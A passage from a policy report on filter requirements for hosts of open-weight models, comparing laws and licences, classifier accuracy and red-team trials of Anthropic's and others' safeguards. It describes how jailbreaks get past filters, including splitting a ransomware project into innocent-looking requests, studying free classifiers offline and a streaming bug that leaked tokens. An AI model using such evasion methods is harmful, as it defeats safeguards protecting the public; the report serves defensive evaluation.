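The most relevant pledge is Safety by Design, which the child-protection nonprofit Thorn organised with the group All Tech Is Human in April 2024. Its signatories include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the three cloud providers Moonshot was negotiating with over K3, as well as Meta, OpenAI, Mistral and the model hub Civitai. They pledged to assess their own models for the risk of producing child sexual abuse material before hosting them, and to minimise their hosting of other developers' models that produce it.

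This pledge is unusually close to a hosting condition because the three cloud providers have already accepted, in writing, some responsibility for models they did not build. But it is mainly about which models to list. It sets no accuracy standard for filters and no penalty for breaking it, and the companies report on their own progress. Google's fixed filter for such material shows what a stricter version might look like in a product.

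Partnership on AI's 2024 guidance covers more harms but recommends only that hosts monitor use and enforce their terms. It is advice, so a host can ignore it without breaking a promise.

Developers could write a stronger duty to filter into their licences, since a host needs permission to use the weights commercially. So far they have mostly just recommended filters. Meta's Llama licence includes an acceptable use policy that forbids uses such as creating malicious code or exploiting children, and Meta encourages people to run Llama Guard alongside the model. The licence does not require hosts to run Llama Guard or any other filter, so Google could drop Llama Guard from its Llama 4 service without losing the right to offer the model.

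OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence with no conditions about safety filters. Its model card warns that some developers will need extra safeguards to match the protection that OpenAI's own services provide, but it does not require hosts to add them.

The Kimi K3 licence has a stronger mechanism, since it requires large hosts to enter a separate agreement. The clause that Willison quoted doesn't mention filters, but it shows that a developer of open weights can make large hosts negotiate, which neither Meta nor OpenAI did with a safety requirement. A developer that added a filter clause could withdraw permission from a host that broke it, provided the developer found out. It might also lose hosts to a rival model with no such clause, which a law covering all models would avoid.

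### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Does it bind a host that only runs someone else's model? | Harms | Required standard | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Yes, if it serves the public in China | 31 risks, many of them political | Input detection; 90% of raw model answers acceptable | Suspension of the service, under the Interim Measures |
| Australia, 2024 standard | Sometimes; lighter duties for hubs and sellers to business | Child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material | Prevent it, with no set accuracy | Up to A$49.5 million |
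| EU, Article 5 amendment | Yes, if the host counts as a provider | Non-consensual intimate material; child sexual abuse material | Reasonable and adequate, in line with the state of the art | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Safety by Design | Signatories only | Child sexual abuse material | Minimise hosting of models that produce it | None |
| Partnership on AI, 2024 | No; advice only | Misuse in general | Monitor use and enforce terms | None |
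| Llama licence | Yes | Prohibited uses, including malicious code | No filter required | Loss of the licence |
| gpt-oss licence | Yes | None specified | No filter required | None for lack of a filter |

None of these laws, licences or pledges sets both a minimum recall and a maximum false positive rate for the host's own filter. China's rules come closest, and a drafter could adapt their paired tests by applying them to the whole service, with the filter on, instead of to the raw model. The Australian and European texts are more useful for deciding who is responsible, though under both, that responsibility can easily pass to the host's customers.

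### Why abusive images were easier to agree on

The European, Australian and Safety by Design texts all single out child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers already had much of the definition, and nobody had to negotiate again over whether the material was harmful. The EU ban refers to a 2011 directive, and the Australian standard can rely on databases of images that recognised organisations have already verified.

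A classifier can also identify an abusive image largely from the image itself. It can't identify dangerous dual-use knowledge (information with both legitimate and dangerous uses) in the same way, because the harm depends on who is reading and what else they know. The same explanation of how a virus infects cells may help a student, a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack.

The list of exceptions for abusive images is correspondingly short. For child sexual abuse material, the EU's preamble mentions authorities investigating crimes and testers checking whether a system complies. Exceptions for attack code would have to cover a whole profession of security researchers. The victims of abusive images are also easier to identify than those of an AI-assisted biological attack, who are hypothetical for now. Michael McNamara, one of the members who led the legislation through the European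 Parliament, defended the ban in Parliament's *AI Act* announcement by saying that these apps humiliate real people, overwhelmingly women.

The EU had to justify even this narrow ban as a limit on free expression and the freedom to run a business. Its preamble calls the prohibitions "closely tailored" and explains at length what they exclude, including cartoons, clothing try-on apps, medical simulations and edits that change only a picture's background. If an agreement about nude images needs so many exclusions, one about chemistry or computer security will need more.

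Australia's standard imposes weaker duties for content that is harder to define. Providers of high impact AI services must prevent child sexual exploitation material and pro-terror material, which includes instructions for terrorist acts. For detailed instruction in other crimes, they generally must respond to breaches of their terms once they become aware of them. This duty covers only material that lacks justification, a judgment that takes into account its scientific, legal or educational merit. The ransomware request would probably fall into this second category, so the host would have to enforce a usage policy but not build a filter.

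China's list is much broader, but it is weak evidence that hosts could agree on filtering dual-use knowledge, because the state did not need their agreement and most of the additional items concern political speech, discrimination and commercial wrongs. Hosts elsewhere might reasonably fear that a list that starts with weapons could expand to cover similar subjects.

A clause on child sexual abuse material is therefore the easiest part of a hosting condition to agree on, especially for cloud providers that have already signed Safety by Design. But it would do little about cyber and biological risks, which are the most common reasons for proposing the condition. A company hosting text models could comply with both Safety by Design and the EU ban and still provide working ransomware to any user who asked for it.

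## How accurately classifiers separate harmful from harmless requests

A filter that covers cyberattacks needs a classifier that flags a request for ransomware but not a system administrator's question about how ransomware spreads. Hosts can download several safety classifiers for free, so they would not have to build their own. The accuracy of these classifiers is hard to judge because developers disagree about what counts as harmful, and most test sets contain a much larger share of harmful text than a host is likely to receive.

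### Three designs

Meta's 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 is a generative guard, a language model that writes its verdict as text. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the host's software assembles a prompt from a list of 14 hazard categories, the conversation so far and an instruction to judge only the last message. Llama Guard then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories that the message violates. For the ransomware request, a correct verdict would be "unsafe" and "S2", the code for non-violent crimes, which include hacking and malware. To check the hosted model's answer, the software adds it to the conversation and runs Llama Guard again. Hosts can rewrite the category descriptions, although Meta trained the guard on the original ones.

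An encoder scores every label in one pass over the whole text, without generating any text itself. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters, a fortieth of the size of Llama Guard 4. It processes the names of the labels (safe and unsafe, 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak techniques) together with the text that follows them. A small network then turns the encoder's internal representation of each label into a probability. GLiGuard reports every harm category that scores at least 0.5, and a fixed rule counts a request as unsafe if any harm category is reported, even when the overall score came out as safe.

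A reasoning guard classifies text using a policy that the host supplies with it. OpenAI published one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in two sizes in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies to the text, then gives a conclusion. To cover a new harm, a host can edit the policy, whereas a conventional classifier would need retraining on new examples. This could be useful for a hosting condition, because the agreement could contain the policy and every host could apply the same wording.

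The policy has to separate dangerous requests from innocent ones on the same subject. The testing company Artificial Analysis wrote a policy for this model under which asking how to build a pipe bomb is a violation, but asking which terrorist attacks were the deadliest is not.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a reasoning guard, particularly on complex risks, and that a reasoning guard can take a lot of time and computing power. Newer models combine features of these designs. For example, PolicyLM takes a written policy but returns scores for several categories in a single pass, according to *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026).

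### Scores and thresholds

To test a classifier, researchers run it on texts that they have already labelled harmful or harmless. They often report a single number, F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A classifier that never raises a false alarm but catches only 10% of harmful texts has 100% precision, 10% recall and an F1 of 18%.

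Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful texts but also blocks more harmless ones. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reports a test of 14 guards on 79,331 texts. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen Guard, sorts texts into safe, controversial and unsafe. If a host blocks only the unsafe texts, it catches 47% of the harmful ones (recall), and 89% of the texts it blocks are harmful (precision). If it also blocks the controversial texts, recall rises to 84% and precision falls to 69%.

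The stricter setting improves F1 from 61% to 76%, but the same results imply that it also raises the false positive rate from about 7% to 46%. F1 does not show how much worse this is for ordinary users, because it leaves out harmless texts that the classifier correctly lets through, and because harmful texts make up 55% of the test set.

Harsh and colleagues prefer the stricter setting because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. That may be right for a children's app, but a general-purpose host could not block almost half of its harmless traffic. Its false-alarm rate would probably be lower than the rate on the texts tested, however.

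### Llama Guard 4 on its maker's test and on others

Meta tested Llama Guard 4 as an output filter on its own test set. NVIDIA, which also offers the model, reproduces the results. In English, the filter caught 69% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones, for an F1 score of 61%. It caught four percentage points more of the harmful answers than Llama Guard 3 and raised fewer false alarms. Across seven other languages, including French, Hindi and Thai, it caught an average of 43% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless ones, for an F1 score of 51%.

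These figures are averages over 13 equally weighted hazard categories, including defamation and false claims about elections, which Meta warns may need up-to-date facts to judge. Recall on weapons or malware could be much higher or lower than 69%, so a host that cares mainly about those harms can't rely on the average.

Other tests of Llama Guard 4 gave very different results. Harsh and colleagues measured a recall of 33%. Zaratiana and colleagues report an F1 of 82.5% on requests and 70.8% on answers, averaged over several public test sets. The test sets use different definitions of harm. Harsh and colleagues count profanity as harmful, but Llama Guard has no category for it and caught only 12% of the profane texts, compared with 81% of the violent ones.

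Harsh and colleagues also removed cybercrime, terrorism and weapons from their data because they classed these as security rather than safety, so the low score they report for Llama Guard 4 is weak evidence about the harms a hosting condition would most likely cover. More broadly, *GuardSet-X* (2025) criticizes many tests of guards for relying on ad hoc lists of risks rather than actual safety policies.

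### Results from 2026

Newer and smaller classifiers do better than Llama Guard 4 on public tests. Zaratiana and colleagues at Fastino Labs compared the company's own classifier, GLiGuard, with six generative guards on five test sets of requests and four of answers.

| Classifier | Parameters | Average F1, requests | Average F1, answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 89.4% | 69.3% |
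| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 88.7% | 84.1% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 88.0% | 82.4% |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 87.7% | 82.7% |
| NemoGuard | 8 billion | 84.6% | 75.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 82.5% | 70.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 69.6% | 66.5% |

The largest guard model did worst, so a rule requiring a guard model of a certain size would achieve little. All seven guard models did better on requests than on answers. Their weaker performance on answers matters most for hosts of modified models that no longer refuse anything, since these hosts rely on the output filter.

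The averages also hide large differences between test sets. GLiGuard scored 99% on requests from HarmBench, a collection of plainly harmful tasks, but 69% on a set of moderation examples from OpenAI. It scored 74% on answers from XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, while WildGuard scored 95%. Zaratiana and colleagues say GLiGuard still needs to become less sensitive to harmless "trigger words" and better at spotting harmful intent framed as role-play. Sensitivity to trigger words would be a nuisance for security researchers, who often use them in their ordinary work.

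Step-by-step reasoning does not seem to improve accuracy on these tests. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same small language model twice on the same data, once to write out its reasoning before the verdict and once to give only the verdict. Both versions had an F1 score of about 81.4%. LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter encoder Na trained on that data, reached 82.9%.

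The difference was much larger when Na set the thresholds so that each guard wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless texts. LeanGuard still caught 44.8% of the harmful ones, while a reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Na attributes this gap to the reasoning guard's scores, which are nearly all close to 0 or 1 and so leave little room to separate the most suspicious texts from the rest. Na studied small models trained in one way, so a larger model such as gpt-oss-safeguard may behave differently. Still, a guard with an F1 in the eighties can evidently catch fewer than half of harmful texts when its false positive rate has to be low.

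General classifiers do worse when the harm depends on expert knowledge. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law. One request is for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so this is a request for help misleading investors, although none of its words look dangerous.

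| Classifier | F1 on specialist requests |
|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 93.3% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1% |
| Microsoft's Azure classifier | 14.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.5% |

The Azure classifier, which Microsoft uses in its default filter, scored very low partly because its four harm categories do not include fraud or bad professional advice. ExpGuard had an advantage because Choi and colleagues trained it on data they had produced in much the same way as the test data. Without the specialist part of that training data, its score fell to 85.3%, about the same as WildGuard's.

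Some of the labels are debatable too. A trial lawyer might well ask how to question potential jurors so as to exclude those with diverse viewpoints, but Choi and colleagues label that request harmful. If specialists can disagree about this request, they will probably also disagree about requests in virology. Experts checked only the finance items.

The share of harmful texts in a test set can affect F1 as much as the choice of classifier. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compared classifiers from several companies on 7,232 prompts. Artificial Analysis worked with NVIDIA, which makes some of the classifiers, but says it did the analysis independently. The prompts came from three public sets. ToxicChat supplied 5,083 real messages to a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic. XSTest supplied 450 handwritten prompts, 200 of them harmful, and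 WildGuardTest supplied the remaining 1,699.

Artificial Analysis averaged the three F1 scores with equal weight. Suppose a classifier had a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11% on all three benchmarks, matching Llama Guard 4's English results. Its F1 would be about 76% on XSTest but 44% on ToxicChat, because harmful prompts are rarer in ToxicChat. Artificial Analysis concludes that no single guard is best for every product, and it reports recall and the share of safe prompts allowed alongside F1. An agreement should also use those two figures, because neither depends on the share of test prompts that are harmful.

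### One million requests

Harmful requests are probably much rarer on a general-purpose host than in any of these test sets. As an illustration, suppose that 1,000 out of one million requests are harmful. The actual share will differ between hosts.

With a recall of 69%, the filter catches 690 of the 1,000 harmful requests and misses 310. With a false positive rate of 11%, it also flags 109,890 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore about 0.6%, meaning it blocks about 159 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops.

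The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds that a flagged request is harmful = odds before the check × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

Before the classifier checks a request, the odds that it is harmful are 1 to 999. Dividing the 69% recall by the 11% false positive rate gives about 6.3, so a flag raises those odds to 1 to 159. Even with perfect recall, only 0.9% of flagged requests would be harmful if the false positive rate stayed the same. For half of the flagged requests to be harmful at the current recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 11% to about 0.07%.

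The next table shows how the result changes with different filters. The third row uses LeanGuard's results at a 1% false positive rate, and the last two rows add a hypothetical second classifier.

| Filter | Harmful requests caught, of 1,000 | Harmless requests blocked, of 999,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% recall, 11% false positives | 690 | 109,890 | 0.6% |
| 69% recall, 0.1% false positives | 690 | 999 | 41% |
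| 44.8% recall, 1% false positives | 448 | 9,990 | 4% |
| First row, then a second classifier | 621 | 1,099 | 36% |
| 95% recall and 20% false positives, then a second classifier | 855 | 1,998 | 30% |

A single flag from the filter in the first row is too weak a reason for a host to close an account. Several flags on one account are better evidence, but they can't be treated as independent, because a novelist or a penetration tester, who attacks systems with their owners' permission, may trigger the same false alarm every day.

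### Why the rate on real traffic may differ

The false positive rate on ordinary traffic could be much lower than 11%. Testers often choose harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, because easy examples would not distinguish between classifiers. Many requests to a host are probably for things like code, translations and summaries, which look nothing like those test examples.

The number of false alarms also depends on which categories a filter enforces. Llama Guard's categories include specialised medical, legal and financial advice, as well as erotica. A filter that enforced them all would flag many requests that a host is happy to allow. A host that only wanted to block help with weapons and serious cyberattacks could drop the advice and erotica categories, which would probably remove a large share of the false alarms.

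The rate could also be higher for hosts with many customers in security or medicine, because more of their harmless requests will contain suspicious words. Meta measured the 11% on answers, while the example applies it to requests. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering requests reduced violations more than filtering answers did, but also led to more refusals overall.

A host can estimate the false positive rate on its own traffic just by counting the requests that the filter flags. When harmful requests are very rare, almost everything the filter flags is a false alarm, so the share of all requests that it flags is close to the false positive rate. In the example, the filter flags 11.06% of requests, and the true false positive rate is 11%. Counting flags doesn't require storing requests, so even a company that promises not to store customers' data could do this.

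Recall is harder to measure on live traffic because the host does not know which harmful requests the filter missed. To measure it, the host has to run the filter on texts that someone has already identified as harmful.

### Adding a second classifier

A host can reduce false alarms by sending the requests that one classifier flags to a second, stronger classifier, and blocking only those that both flag. In the fourth row of the table, the first classifier flags 110,580 requests. If the second flags 90% of the harmful requests among them and 1% of the harmless ones, the host blocks 621 harmful requests and 1,099 harmless ones. That is 10% fewer harmful requests blocked than with the first classifier alone, but 99% fewer harmless ones.

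The second classifier cannot catch harmful requests that the first one missed, so the first should have a low threshold. In the last row, the first classifier catches 95% of harmful requests but also flags a fifth of the harmless ones. After the second check, the host blocks 855 harmful requests and still only 0.2% of the harmless ones.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers with high recall pick out the relevant content, and an internal reasoning model then examines it in detail. The slower model processes only a fraction of the traffic, which reduces the computation needed. Ponak and colleagues' guide from ROOST, a nonprofit that promotes open safety tools, also covers passing difficult cases from a small model to a larger one.

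The 90% and 1% in the example are optimistic assumptions. The harmless requests that reach the second classifier are ones the first misclassified, so they are harder than average to classify. If both classifiers were trained on similar data, they may make the same mistakes. A reasoning guard that applies a written policy might make different mistakes from a small encoder, which would be a good reason to pair them.

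### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests use short, single texts. Na found that LeanGuard needed only the first 512 tokens, a few hundred words, to match a reasoning guard. This is probably because most public test items are short or have their decisive content near the beginning. But customers increasingly use agents that work for hours and read many files, and a harmful instruction could appear long after the first 512 tokens. Artificial Analysis says future tests should cover, among other things, conversations with several turns and tool calls.

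Someone can also divide a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. A person building ransomware might ask for a program that encrypts files, then for one that finds backup drives, then for a polite payment notice. A classifier that checks each request separately is unlikely to flag any of them. Llama Guard can consider earlier messages in a conversation, but this doesn't help if the customer starts a new conversation for each part or uses several accounts. To catch this, a host would have to keep some records and connect requests over time.

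The specialist test by Choi and colleagues does not cover biology or computer security, but it suggests that general classifiers would miss some dangerous requests in both fields. The answers in that collection also came from a small model released in 2023. An output filter on Kimi K3 would have to judge longer and more technical answers, which could be harder.

Harsh and colleagues tested only English, as did Choi and colleagues. Llama Guard 4's recall of 43% in other languages suggests that English results overstate how well classifiers protect a host with customers around the world. Mozilla.ai's *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026) argues for evaluating guards in particular languages and contexts instead of relying on a general result.

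Few of the people who wrote the harmful test prompts were trying to evade the classifier being tested. A determined customer will reword a blocked request until it gets through, so recall on a fixed set of prompts is best read as an upper limit on recall against that customer.

### An accuracy clause that hosts could meet

An agreement could reasonably include an accuracy standard, but that standard should not be a minimum F1 score. A host could raise its F1 without improving its filter by choosing a test set with a larger share of harmful texts.

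The clause should first set a maximum false positive rate on ordinary traffic, well below 1%. At 0.1%, a host would wrongly block about 1,000 requests in a million, which many customers would never notice. The clause should also set a separate, looser limit for harmless questions about biology and security, since the overall rate could be very low even if the filter blocked most of the work of a few professions.

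It should then set a minimum recall for each harm on the agreed list, measured at the threshold the host uses for customers. Without the threshold requirement, a host could pass the recall test with a strict setting and the false positive test with a lenient one. Separate minimums prevent good results on hate speech from offsetting poor results on weapons. The tests should cover the main languages in which the host sells its service and include long sessions as well as single prompts.

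The evidence does not yet support requiring very high recall. LeanGuard's recall of 44.8% at a 1% false positive rate suggests that at least some good open classifiers could not meet a rule requiring 90% across a broad list of harms. A filter with two classifiers and a short list of harms might do considerably better, but someone would have to test it on weapons and malware before the parties could agree on a figure.

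Until then, the agreement could require hosts to match the recall of the best openly available filter on the same test, and update that benchmark every year. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, used a similar principle in July 2026 for its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which consists entirely of defences that developers of leading models already use (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). More open classifiers are also becoming available for a yearly comparison. Mistral, for instance, has published the weights of Shieldstral, which it built partly to screen requests and answers in its own product Vibe (Ponak, *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*).

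An independent tester should keep part of the test set secret and replace it regularly, much as China's standard requires monthly updates to its question banks. Otherwise, hosts could train their classifiers on the test. The tester should also send the prompts through the live service, so that the result covers the whole system, including any filter on answers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a similar index for models. Models score higher both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and the index includes prompts with common adversarial techniques.

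## What happens when skilled testers attack the filters

Red teams are people who attack a system so that its owner can repair it. Their attacks give a more direct measure of how long a filter would hold off a customer who keeps rewording a blocked request, which tests on fixed prompts can't show. Anthropic has published the most detailed trials, all on its own filters. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and FAR.AI have tested several companies' models.

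These testers look mainly for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the filter on most harmful questions in a subject. Someone making a chemical weapon needs correct answers at many steps, and a novice can't tell which answers are wrong. An occasional lapse in the filter therefore helps a novice much less than a method that keeps working.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

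*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an input filter and an output filter for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filters should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked items include purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed items include explaining high-school chemistry.

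A language model without safety training then wrote questions and answers for each category. Anthropic's software translated and paraphrased them and added known jailbreaks, while a model generated new attacks. Anthropic trained the classifiers on all of this and a pool of harmless text. To cover a new harm, it can edit the list and generate new examples.

The output classifier gives a new score after every token, predicting whether the whole answer will turn out to be harmful.

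Anthropic invited 405 testers through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying people to report security flaws, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 a report for a method that would extract detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Unlike real attackers, the testers learned from Anthropic how the system was built and, for most of the programme, which of their answers had succeeded.

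The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine reports had answers to more than six questions at that level. When Sharma and colleagues required the same detail as the unguarded model, no report had answers to more than five.

One reported attack seemed to succeed completely, but only because a bug in the software around the classifier let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A host could make the same mistake with any classifier, however accurate.

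The system that resisted these testers refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, which was too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then built a version that needed less computation and covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. According to Anthropic, it cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. But the human testers spent their 4,720 hours attacking the earlier prototype, so those hours don't show that a filter can resist people for that long while refusing so little.

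Later trials of a practical version went less well. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers found four methods that got the guarded model to answer every target question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. On average, each method took 27 hours to find.

### The 2026 successor

The first design checked the question and the answer separately, which is a weakness because some answers look harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the two together. This made the system more robust but increased the computation it needed by half.

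To reduce computation, they run a small first check before the larger one, like the pairs of classifiers in the previous section. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a small calculation on the numbers that the main model produces internally as it writes. Because the main model has already computed those numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

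| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious bypasses per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A bypass counts as serious here if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

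Testers spent 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one serious bypass, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. At the first design's rate they would have found between three and four, so finding one is encouraging but could partly be luck. At the two-classifier system's rate they would have found about 1.7, which is hardly different from one. The evidence that the final system uses less computation is much stronger than the evidence that it allows fewer bypasses.

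A paid trial can also miss what more skilled people would find. In the trial of the two-classifier system, no single method got the system to answer every question in detail. However, experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Getting past the filter often makes the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two bypass methods affected Claude Opus 4 on a test of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and to 32.3% with the other. The size of the gap between the two methods suggests that an attacker who keeps looking may find one that reduces accuracy less.

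### How long outside testers need

AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two models released six months apart. The testers needed 10 minutes to get the first to help with biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. They needed more than seven hours and a new method for the second.

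More recent figures are similar. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk, gives times of about 30 minutes for some companies' models and five hours for others. These tests cover different models and subjects, so they do not show a trend, but they suggest that an expert needs roughly a working day to get past strong safeguards. AISI expects a novice to need far longer.

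AISI attributes the differences mostly to the effort that companies put into their defences. More capable models are not much harder to attack. In one public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Even within a single model, AISI usually finds it much easier to get harmful answers on subjects other than biology.

In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four closed models and estimated how much an attacker with its toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimates were $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and FAR.AI's launch announcement. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one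 this way would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI held some attacks back, and it warns that an attacker with real expertise could find many more vulnerabilities. The comparison is still useful for judging a hosting condition because Google has far more money and staff for this work than most hosts do. If one of its flagship models could be broken for $278, a small host is unlikely to do much better on its own.

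### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn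 on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the government's approach as volatile and bad for security.

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the technique that Amazon had reported. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many more. When the classifier blocks a request, users see a notice, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

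The 99% result applies to one known technique, so it doesn't predict how well the classifier would do against the next one. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards before and after the change and considers both versions extraordinarily strong. FAR.AI's July result is more independent support.

Anthropic also argues that the original bypass was not very dangerous. It found that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion. If Anthropic is right, the export controls cut off everyone's access to a model over a capability that customers could already get from several others.

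### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 rests partly on where it set the threshold. Anthropic sorts requests about computer security into four groups:

- Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders. Ransomware is in this group.
- High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits, are everyday work for professional testers but would also serve a criminal. Fable 5 blocks them for now, because Anthropic cannot yet reliably tell who is authorised to do such work.
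- Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but blocks a large fraction.
- Benign uses include debugging, installing patches and analysing malicious software in order to defend against it. Anthropic doesn't intend to block these.

The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks anyway. Because of this margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only requests that are unlikely to do harm. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

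Jailbreaks therefore fall into three kinds. A minor jailbreak lets through a request from the margin, or sometimes an ambiguous one. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, to be minor.

A host could copy the margin simply by lowering its classifier's threshold, but a poor classifier may still miss a disguised dangerous request.

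### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Governments and companies had no agreed way to judge how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output speeds up the work of experts |
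| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The total score determines the jailbreak's level, from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the score seems to understate the danger, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

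Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

That rule makes sense for a closed model that can do things no other model can. It works badly for hosts of open-weight models, because anyone with enough hardware can run the same weights without a filter. On a literal reading, almost every jailbreak of a host's filter would have zero capability gain, so hosts would almost never have to repair one. A hosting condition would need a different baseline, such as what a customer without their own hardware could get from hosts that comply.

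### From Anthropic's filters to a host's

Some of the laboratory evidence does apply to open-weight models. Sharma and colleagues tested how much each layer of the first system contributed, using a sample of their testers' prompts. A model with no safeguards gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and training it to refuse reduced this only to 14%. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. If the classifiers account for most of the reduction, equally good ones should also protect an open-weight model whose own refusals are weak.

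A host also runs the model on its own machines, so it can read the internal numbers that a probe needs. Each model would need a separately trained probe, and a customer's modified version might need another, since fine-tuning can change those numbers.

But the free classifiers a host can install are not equal to Anthropic's. Anthropic built its classifiers from its own Claude models, trained them on large numbers of attacks and did not publish them. Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers resist jailbreaks better. A classifier with 0.3 billion parameters may do well on public tests and still filter Kimi K3 poorly, because Kimi K3 can follow much more complicated requests than the classifier can.

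Attackers can also download a free classifier and study it on their own computers, where no host sees their failed attempts. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, had to send every attempt through Anthropic's service.

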